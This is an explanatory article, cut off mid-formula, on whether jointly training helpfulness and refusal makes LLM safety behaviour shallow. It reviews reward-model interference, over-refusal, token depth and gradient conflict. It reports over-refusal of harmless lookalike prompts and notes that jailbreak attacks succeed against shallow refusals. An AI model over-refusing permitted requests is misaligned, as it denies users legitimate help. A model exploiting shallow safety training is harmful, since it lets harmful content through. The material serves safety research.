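# Whether training helpfulness and refusal together makes safety behaviour shallow

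## How helpfulness and refusal are trained together

A chat model is a language model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Developers usually want it to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A refusal here is an answer that declines a request as harmful. Developers usually teach both behaviours through joint training, in which one model is trained for helpfulness and refusal in the same stage, on mixed data or with one combined reward.

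Refusals trained this way are often easy to bypass or remove. Some researchers blame joint training. They argue that the two goals conflict, so the model learns a shallow form of refusal that is entangled with helpfulness. Others attribute the shallowness to the mathematical objective of training, to the near-identical wording of refusals, or to safety being introduced late in training.

### From pretrained model to chat model

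A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed in use. Its activations are temporary numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular text. A gradient gives whether a small change to each weight would raise or lower the training error, or loss, and at what rate. Training lowers the loss in many small steps.

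Pretraining, by far the largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training process of an open family of models, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A pretrained model has most of the knowledge a chat model needs, but it does not reliably refuse harmful requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), 39.0% of the smaller Olmo 3 base model's answers to harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark were unsafe.

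In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training the model on example requests paired with good answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the example answer. The model therefore learns to refuse the same way it learns to give any other answer, by imitating examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers, mostly refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. Only 500 to 1,000 were enough to make a small model substantially less harmful. Safety sets supply a similar share of the SFT data for the smaller version of Olmo 3 Think, the branch of the Olmo 3 family that writes out its reasoning, at about 4% of 2.27 million examples. Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 8.9% on SORRY-Bench after this stage.

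SFT shows the model good answers but not how they differ from bad ones. Preference data show this difference through pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harmful requests, then pooled them to train one scoring model.

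Such a scoring model is called a reward model. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and gives the answer a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

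$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one, 𝔼 is the average over all pairs, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives a predicted preference of 50% and a loss of 0.69, while a gap of 3 gives 95% and 0.05. The formula doesn't include the reason for a label, so an answer preferred for being more useful and an answer preferred for being less dangerous both enter as a positive gap on the same scale.

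In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

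The model in training is π, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. The KL divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far their probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for departing from the starting model, and in practice it can be very small. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out of their RL stage.

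Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalised objective, in which the best model multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can afford to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives *r* = β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log *Z*(*x*), and the awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, *Z* cancels:

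$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This loss uses only probabilities from the language model and its frozen starting copy, the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the model still ranks the pair wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint remains implicit in the terms for the reference model.

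Olmo 3 Think went through both later stages, DPO and RL. Safety prompts made up about 6% of the 200,000 prompts in its DPO data. The RL stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but had no safety category. Latif and colleagues found that the unsafe rate rose after DPO and fell to 7.6% after RL. Both the data and the objective change between stages, so these figures do not isolate the cause of the later changes, but they do show that the large gain came during SFT.

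### Two requests with four words in common

Bianchi and colleagues mention two similar questions, the harmful "How can I kill someone?" and the harmless "How can I kill weeds?" Suppose the SFT data contain both. The answer to the first might open with "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model", as a refusal in their data does, while the answer to the second opens with gardening advice. At the first token of the answer, the two inputs differ by only one word, and the gradients from both examples adjust the same weights. The first example raises the probability of an apology after a question about killing, and the second lowers it. With enough examples of each kind, the model can learn to rely on the last word. If refusals are plentiful and harmless lookalikes are rare, a cruder rule that refuses any question containing "kill" fits the data nearly as well.

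The same conflict appears in the preference data. The refusal is the preferred response to the harmful request, but the advice is the preferred response to the question about weeds, so the reward model has to score the same refusal high after one prompt and low after the other. Some developers instead train a separate reward model for each goal and combine the scores into one number to maximise, which is called scalarisation. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses a typical form, *w*·*R*<sub>helpful</sub> + (1 − *w*)·*R*<sub>harmless</sub>, where the weight *w* sets the trade-off between the goals. If the model refuses to discuss weeds, a high harmlessness score can then partly offset the low helpfulness score.

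Joint training can use different reward rules for harmful and benign prompts, and *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one such method. For benign prompts, the rule includes a minimum over scores, so that a safe but useless answer cannot earn a high reward from its safety score alone. The method applies the KL penalty only to benign prompts.

Refusing the weeds question is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two standard tests for it, XSTest and OR-Bench, both built from harmless prompts that sound risky. The attack success rate measures the opposite error. It is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Neither measure is very informative alone, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

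More refusal data can reduce harmful compliance but increase over-refusal. With 2,000 safety examples, the model of Bianchi and colleagues gave exaggeratedly cautious answers to more than half of 50 XSTest prompts, possibly, they suggest, because the training data held too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a similar problem in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. When its developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 and kept the general examples fixed, the general share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6% and over-refusal nearly doubled. The over-refusal test had only 34 prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Adding refusals also changes the proportions of the mixture, which can confound any experiment on joint training.

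The training method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models using three methods: plain SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The table gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, followed by the over-refusal rate on XSTest, both in per cent.

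| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Plain SFT | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

In all three models, plain SFT does worse on both errors than either alternative. The two SFT variants used the same mixture of 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, so the gap between them cannot come from mixing itself. ORPO needed preference pairs and used a different set of prompts. The advantage of reasoning depends on the test. On WildJailbreak, a second collection of attacks, the reasoning-trained Llama had an attack success rate of 45.3%, compared with 47.8% after plain SFT.

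### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers who call refusal shallow often mean that it has little token depth, which is how far into an answer safety training has changed the model's word probabilities. Token depth can be measured by the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base model at each position. *ShallowDefend* (2026) notes that in current models the difference lies almost entirely in the first few tokens. Safety training therefore does little to stop a harmful answer once it gets past those tokens.

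"Shallow" can also mean that one direction, or a handful of directions, in the model's activations controls refusal. The activations at one layer are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A refusal direction is a direction in that space that makes the model refuse more when added to the activations and less when removed. Nguyen and colleagues build on earlier work that characterised refusal by a single direction.

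Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) focus instead on durability. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, they try to explain why alignment is often fragile under later training. Refusals can weaken even under benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data that contains nothing harmful.

A model can be shallow in one of these ways and not in another, because they concern different things: output probabilities, activations, and how behaviour shifts when weights change. For example, one model might still be able to switch to a refusal a hundred tokens into an answer, but rely on the same single direction in its activations every time. Another might spread refusal over many components that all affect only the opening words. We can't infer from either description how much the model would forget in later training.

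Experiments have also changed these properties separately. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), presenting preference data in stages made the suppression of unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strong as under standard DPO. This is a gain in token depth, and we cannot infer from it how many directions are involved. In Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning-trained Llama, the refusal signal rose gradually across the layers without a sharp peak, but the WildJailbreak result barely improved. Early action is not always a defect either. The method in *ShallowDefend* deliberately keeps the safety intervention near the start, but replaces the stock apology with an assessment of the request and an explicit decision.

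Two behaviours are entangled if they rely on the same internal parts, so that changing one changes the other. Entanglement describes a relation between refusal and helpfulness, whereas token depth, number of directions and durability describe refusal alone. Refusal could depend on a single direction that helpful answers never use, which would make it shallow but not entangled. It would be entangled if it ran through hundreds of components that helpful answers also use.

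When Nguyen and colleagues pushed the activations of the plain-SFT Llama along its refusal direction, its accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero. Gemma, after the same SFT, stayed between 53% and 55% under a similar intervention. They infer that safety and general ability overlap in Llama but are separable in Gemma. The comparison is rough because the interventions did not target the same layers in both models. If the inference is right, though, a shared training mixture does not by itself determine how much safety and general ability overlap.

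### The causal claim and its rivals

The case against joint training rests on two claims: joint training causes interference, where one objective gets worse because another is trained at the same time, and this interference makes refusal shallow. The first claim can be tested by comparing a jointly trained model with models trained for a single goal, using equal amounts of data for that goal. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that jointly trained reward models do worse in this comparison, but the chat models trained with them may not have the same flaw. The second claim needs separate evidence, because interference might only cause over-refusal or less helpful answers, without making refusals any shallower.

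Shallow safety behaviour could also have causes other than training helpfulness and refusal together. One is the training objective. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives small token depth from a harm term and a KL penalty alone, without a helpfulness reward. Another is the wording of refusals. When nearly all refusals begin alike, a model can satisfy its training data by learning a stock opening, and Bai and colleagues suspected that a bare "I can't answer that" was enough for a very good harmlessness score. A third is timing, because safety training usually comes after pretraining has formed most of the model's behaviour. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts from this sequence. The explanations are compatible, and different ones may hold for different kinds of shallowness.

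To tell these causes apart, an experimenter would start from copies of one model, keep the harmful requests fixed and change one feature of training at a time. If interference is the cause, separate rewards for helpfulness and refusal should deepen refusal. If wording is the cause, varying the phrasing of the same refusals should deepen it. If the objective is the cause, neither change should help much, but a loss that also trains the later positions of an answer should. To test timing, the experimenter could copy the design of *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), which gave branches of a model identical SFT and DPO and varied only the final window of pretraining. Each copy would need tests of token depth, internal control and durability, because a change could improve one without affecting the others.

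The effect of joint training is easier to isolate by keeping helpfulness and refusal data in one stage, in the same order and proportions, and separating only the rewards, than by training them in separate stages. Teaching helpfulness first and refusal afterwards also moves refusal later, while reversing the order exposes the refusals to further fine-tuning. A useful control would take a model that is already helpful and train it further on refusals alone. If its refusals were just as shallow, joint training in that stage could not be a necessary cause. The experimenter would also have to check for over-refusal, since a model that declines everything would look robust on every test of attack success.

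## What a reward model learns from mixed preferences

Training usually first combines helpfulness and refusal in the reward model, which scores both with a single number. If joint training makes refusal shallow, the problem could start with a reward that does not distinguish warranted refusals from unwarranted ones.

### How the labels come to contradict each other

Much of the evidence comes from HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' dataset of helpful and harmless comparisons, which developers had used to train more than 500 public reward models by October 2026. Paid online workers talked to a language model and chose between two answers at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which counted as the worse one. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.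 Workers used their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmful", and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

A reward model trained on the pooled data is not given the instruction the worker was following. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information "hidden context".

Sometimes the wording of the prompt makes up for the missing instruction, as in the questions about killing someone and killing weeds. With a borderline question, such as how much of a medicine is dangerous, it may not. A worker looking for the more helpful answer might choose the one with figures, while a worker looking for harm might mark that answer as worse. The labels then conflict on the same prompt, and the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to resolve the conflict.

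Pooling data from different sources can add more such conflicts. Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets and found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chat models, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that general arena votes do little to encourage less harmful answers, unlike the other datasets it compared. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful arena examples, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance. In that dataset, at least, much of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and safety came from labels that could be corrected.

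Another weakness of the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF is that it contains few examples of really good responses to harmful requests. Workers kept choosing the more harmful answer, so conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues wanted models to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation", but their comparisons mostly taught what to avoid. This would limit the quality of refusals even if the helpfulness data were removed.

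### The best score when prompts look alike

Suppose a reward model compares a refusal with a direct answer, and treats a whole group of prompts as the same. Let *q* be the share of labels in the group that favour the refusal, and Δ the refusal's score minus the answer's score. The average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Its slope is σ(Δ) − *q*, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = *q*, which gives

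$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With evenly split labels, *q* = 0.5 and the best gap is 0, so the model gives both responses the same reward. With *q* = 0.8, the gap is about 1.39. If the group has 80 questions about killing people and 20 about killing weeds, the model gives refusal an 80% chance of being preferred for every question, so it ranks all 80 harmful pairs correctly and all 20 harmless ones wrongly.

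A model that can tell harmful questions from harmless ones has a separate *q* for each kind. If one label in ten is wrong in both groups, the best gaps are +2.20 for the harmful questions and −2.20 for the harmless ones. With perfectly consistent labels there is no finite best gap, and training would keep widening both. A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart has the same pooled data, but it has not found a feature of the prompt that separates them.

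The size of the reward gap between refusing and answering matters because the reward is later used to train the chat model. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of refusing rather than answering by about 4, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 20. But a small gap is weak evidence of conflict between goals, because ordinary disagreement among workers also shrinks it.

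When there are many possible answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. The model ranks each answer by its average chance of beating another answer across the hidden contexts. Each win counts equally, however much was at stake. An answer that is slightly more useful than a refusal in 60% of cases and gravely harmful in the other 40% therefore beats the refusal, even though an average of benefits and harms would favour refusing. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only wins and losses can always recover that average. Anthropic's workers recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

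Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models on HH-RLHF, using a version of Llama 2 that *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) identifies as the 7-billion-parameter model. They tested how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts written to trick chat models, and how accurately it judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

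| Training labels | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model did worse than each specialist at that specialist's own task, even though it had all the data from both, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the result. This is direct evidence of interference in a reward model. The trick prompts are also a severe test, because they are designed to make a harmful request hard to recognise or to set helpfulness against safety.

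The conflict between the two goals shows up in the pooled labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward model variants that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In one variant, the conversation and answer accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. Another variant preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of the trick prompts when judged by its average score, but on only 13.4% when judged by the low end of its range, while helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. Some of the damage therefore comes from averaging conflicting preferences into one score. Developers who know in advance that the goals differ can also label the same answers separately for each goal, as Safe RLHF does.

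### Mixing experiments from 2022

Bai and colleagues had already varied the mixture directly. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, always on 42,000 comparisons, and changed the share of harmlessness data from none to all in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would score about 50%, so one that scores well below that tends to prefer the wrong answer, for instance the fuller one when the request is harmful. This reversal doesn't always appear. The harmlessness-only model of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 49.5% on helpfulness, almost exactly chance.

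Training on a mixture removed the reversal, and larger models were less sensitive to its proportions. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggested that a mixed reward model may in effect classify the prompt first and then score the answer accordingly. That is the second case in the worked example, where each kind of prompt has its own *q*.

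They had some evidence that larger models are better at the classifying step. They used a language model's activations to measure how far a prompt lay from typical requests for help, and found that harmful prompts were easier to distinguish in larger models. Given ten harmful examples, a detector built on the largest model scored a random harmful prompt above a random ordinary one about 94% of the time. More recently, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) trained a reward model with several sub-networks on ordinary win-or-lose labels. The sub-networks came to specialise in different domains, although the labels didn't name the domains. But the training included a term that encourages interpretable specialisation, so an ordinary reward model may sort its prompts less neatly.

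Bai and colleagues pooled their helpful and harmless data with comparisons of summaries, and their large models did as well on both as models trained on each alone. One reward model can therefore handle two tasks without doing worse at either. The problem with combining helpfulness and harmlessness is that they can require opposite rankings of similar answers.

### Fifty-four small reward models

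Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examined how mixing helpfulness and harmlessness preferences affects reward models on individual tasks. They started with six small pretrained models (three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2), the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained three reward models from each, one on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness part and one on both. Repeating this with three random seeds gave 54 reward models, which they tested on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks.

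On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, mixing lowered the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 by about one point relative to the average of its two specialists. The smallest SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, lost about six points. Size is not the only factor, since GPT-2 Large also lost about six points, while SmolLM2-360M, which is smaller but newer, lost four. The GPT-2 Large result varied widely between seeds.

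Tanwar and Atanasova's main measure is retention: of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the share that the mixed model also got right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. Retention is a demanding measure, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean the mixed model lost something the specialists had learned. If all three models guessed at random between two answers, at least one specialist would be right on 75% of items, and the mixed model would be right on half of those. Its retention would be 0.5 even though no model had learned anything. Accuracies on individual tasks are easier to interpret.

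The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the models, and retention in the last column. The answer that should score higher is in brackets.

| Task | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful prompts (refusal) | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 | 0.86 |
| XSTest, harmless lookalikes (answer) | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 | 0.68 |
| Offensive requests (refusal) | 99.0 | 18.7 | 87.0 | 0.87 |
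| Dangerous requests (refusal) | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 | 0.43 |
| Do Not Answer (refusal) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 0.33 |
| AlpacaEval Hard (better general answer) | 15.9 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 0.96 |
| LLMBar Neighbor (less showy, correct answer) | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 0.24 |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that coarse behaviour, such as generic helpfulness and simple refusal, survives mixing, while more specialised behaviour degrades. This would fit the case against joint training, since a reward that favours refusal on obvious cases but is unreliable elsewhere could teach a chat model a crude habit of refusing.

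I find the pattern in the table less tidy than that.

The mixed models preferred the dangerous answer to a refusal more often than not, even though dangerous requests are as clear a case for refusal as offensive ones. Accuracy on dangerous requests rose with model size, from 15% in the smallest mixed SmolLM2 to 36% in the middle one and 69% in the largest.

The two XSTest rows are also evidence against the idea that mixing destroys a fine distinction. The harmlessness specialist favours refusal almost everywhere, and the helpfulness specialist favours answering almost everywhere. Averaged over the harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes, they score 52% and 51%, barely above chance, while the mixed model scores 75%. The mixed model does worse than each specialist on the half of the test where that specialist's default is correct, but it is the only one of the three that usefully separates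 the two kinds of prompt. Neither specialist's training data included contrasting examples, so neither was trained to tell the two kinds apart.

Something similar may explain the low retention on LLMBar, whose adversarial pairs set a correct answer against one that merely looks more helpful. The harmlessness specialist does well there, which Tanwar and Atanasova take as a sign of robustness, but it picks the better answer on AlpacaEval Hard only 16% of the time. A model that tends to prefer the less forthcoming answer would produce both results without being able to tell which answer is better. The mixed model may therefore have failed to retain a bias that happened to suit LLMBar, rather than robustness.

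Their finding on score margins is harder to dismiss. Even where the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores. In one example, a user asks for an email address. The harmlessness specialist favours refusing, apparently treating the request as a breach of privacy. The helpfulness specialist and the mixed model both favour answering, but the mixed model's score is lower. The worked example predicts this shrinkage when a model is uncertain which kind of prompt it has. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version in their larger models, whose predicted preferences were slightly under-confident after training on the mixture.

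So the behavioural results support the claim that joint training causes interference, but give little support to the claim that this interference makes refusal shallow. Training the reward model on harmlessness alone taught it a cruder rule about when to refuse. The study also trained no chat models, and a reward model scores a finished answer, so its accuracy doesn't measure how far into an answer a chat model's safety training would reach.

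### Neurons that serve both goals

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict in the models' neurons, the individual units in each layer that have one activation value per token. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that specialist's data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50% (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). Random sets drawn from the same layers overlapped by 30%.

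The excess suggests that the two specialists do share neurons, but those neurons may have nothing to do with the goals. Both specialists were trained from the same pretrained model, and some neurons are probably very active on almost any conversation, so they would appear in both sets. Comparing the specialists with a reward model trained on an unrelated task, such as judging summaries, would help to rule this out.

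Tanwar and Atanasova tested what the neurons do by ablating them, that is, setting their activations to zero. Ablating the harmlessness specialist's neurons cut its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the helpfulness specialist's neurons lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They infer that each set of neurons promotes its specialist's goal and suppresses the other.

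Nearly all the individual results move towards chance, which allows a simpler explanation. After ablation, the harmlessness specialist's accuracy on XSTest fell from 99% to 71% on harmful prompts and rose from 6% to 33% on harmless ones. Damage to any part of the model that carries its preference would have this effect, because a weaker blanket preference for refusal makes fewer mistakes on harmless prompts. The effect also varied a great deal between models, and ablation changed very little in GPT-2 Large.

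In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons found only in the harmlessness set lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 0.8 points respectively, and ablating those found only in the helpfulness set lowered it by 0.0 and 0.8. With an overlap of 50%, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but that difference is too small to explain the whole gap. The mixed models seem to depend heavily on neurons that matter for both goals, so their helpfulness and refusal judgements are entangled.

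In the last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the two goals use those neurons in compatible ways. They copied activations from each specialist into the mixed model (activation patching) and checked whether the two sets of activations changed its accuracy in the same direction. A score of +1 means they always did, and −1 means they never did.

| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
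|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Unique to one goal | 0.375 | −0.029 |
| Random, for comparison with unique | 0.000 | 0.019 |

On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons pushed the mixed model in opposite directions depending on which specialist supplied the activations. This is the study's best evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons. The score is close to zero on helpfulness tasks, so the competition appears only on harmlessness tasks. But we would also expect opposite pushes if these neurons carry a general signal for whether to refuse or answer. Each specialist would keep that signal near one end, while a good mixed model would have to adjust it to the prompt. Sharing neurons would then be a problem only where the model misjudges the prompt.

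### Evidence from larger models

Tanwar and Atanasova used one dataset and no model above 1.7 billion parameters because they retrained every weight and lacked the resources to do so at larger scale. Results from Bai and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model suggest that mixing does less harm in larger models. Siththaranjan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model still lost 4.4 points of helpfulness accuracy, but they trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and may leave less room for separating the goals.

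In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety-oriented pairs. On RewardBench, the smaller model scored 92.3% for safety and 89.4% for chat, and the larger scored 94.9% and 89.1%. Changing a small number of labels especially relevant to safety shifted the safety score substantially but barely affected chat, so these models' judgements of safety and chat quality must be at least partly separable. However, the study had no single-goal models for comparison, and the starting models had already been through instruction training. The chat test is also fairly easy, drawing on AlpacaEval and similar pairs of the kind that Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models handled well.

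*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a broader benchmark, tested 19 models on more than 18,000 pairs, including dedicated reward models and general chat models acting as judges. Across all 19, the published accuracies on pairs give a rank correlation of about +0.7 between helpfulness and harmlessness, so models that judge one goal well usually judge the other well too. Among the top ten, the rankings for the two goals had a correlation of −0.57. This does not establish a trade-off, because selecting the top ten can by itself create a negative correlation: a model with a middling score on one goal needs a high score on the other to get in. Neither figure can be attributed to mixing, because the models also differ in size, training data and method.

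The harmlessness results in *RMB* are more informative about fine distinctions, since many of its pairs require a reward model to choose the better of two harmless answers, which it cannot do by favouring a refusal. Even the best models were uneven, doing well on non-violent crime and specialised advice but generally poorly on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual content, some exceeded 70% while others fell below chance. Zhou and colleagues found the same top models much more consistent across helpfulness tasks.

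## Interference when one model is optimised for both goals

A chat model learns helpfulness and refusal with a single set of weights, so a change that improves one behaviour could damage the other, even if the reward model scored every answer correctly. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* found signs of this kind of interference inside reward models. Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one model on several tasks at once, had already developed tools for studying it.

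### Conflicting gradients

Each task has its own loss and therefore its own gradient. Researchers usually compare two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine is negative.

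Take a model with only two weights. Suppose the helpfulness loss falls fastest if the weights move by *h* = (1, 0), and the safety loss falls fastest if they move by *s* = (−1, 2). The cosine is −0.45, so the two conflict. Adding them gives (0, 2), which improves safety but does nothing for helpfulness. Yu and colleagues' remedy is to subtract from each vector the part that points against the other:

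$$s' = s - \frac{s\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h$$

This turns *s* into (0, 2), and the same operation turns *h* into (0.8, 0.4). Their sum is (0.8, 2.4), which improves helpfulness while improving safety as much as before, though the step is longer.

Yu and colleagues point out that conflicting gradients need not be harmful, since averaging them should still lower the combined loss. They expect damage when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss surface curves sharply. A step then improves the dominant task less than the gradients predict and harms the other task more than they predict.

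Later work raised doubts about removing the conflicting part of a gradient. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the method works well only if it handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that this removal may not always be right. *Recon* (2023) found that altering gradients in this way reduced the number of conflicts only slightly and sometimes increased it.

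It is also unclear how often gradients conflict in large language models. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in large-scale training, where task gradients are mostly aligned or close to perpendicular. But a cosine near zero between gradients is hard to interpret in a model with billions of weights, because almost any two directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found cosines of about 0.006 even where significant correlations existed.

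Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, work out what a conflict costs when a model trains on safety and reasoning together. For a small step of size η, the reasoning performance lost because of the safety gradient is approximately

$$-\eta\, (g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{reason}})$$

The loss is positive only when the gradients conflict. Their method then corrects the safety gradient and leaves the reasoning gradient unchanged, so only safety training is weakened. In the two-weight example, with *h* standing for reasoning, the safety vector would keep 89% of its length. They report better safety, less over-refusal and no decline in general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The method also uses new rewards and a new way of selecting training data, so projection may not account for all of these results.

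### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, approach interference through rewards. They consider a model trained on a combined score *s*, such as a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. In one small KL-penalised step, the model multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(η*s*) and rescales, much as in the solution behind DPO. The average reward for objective *m* then changes by

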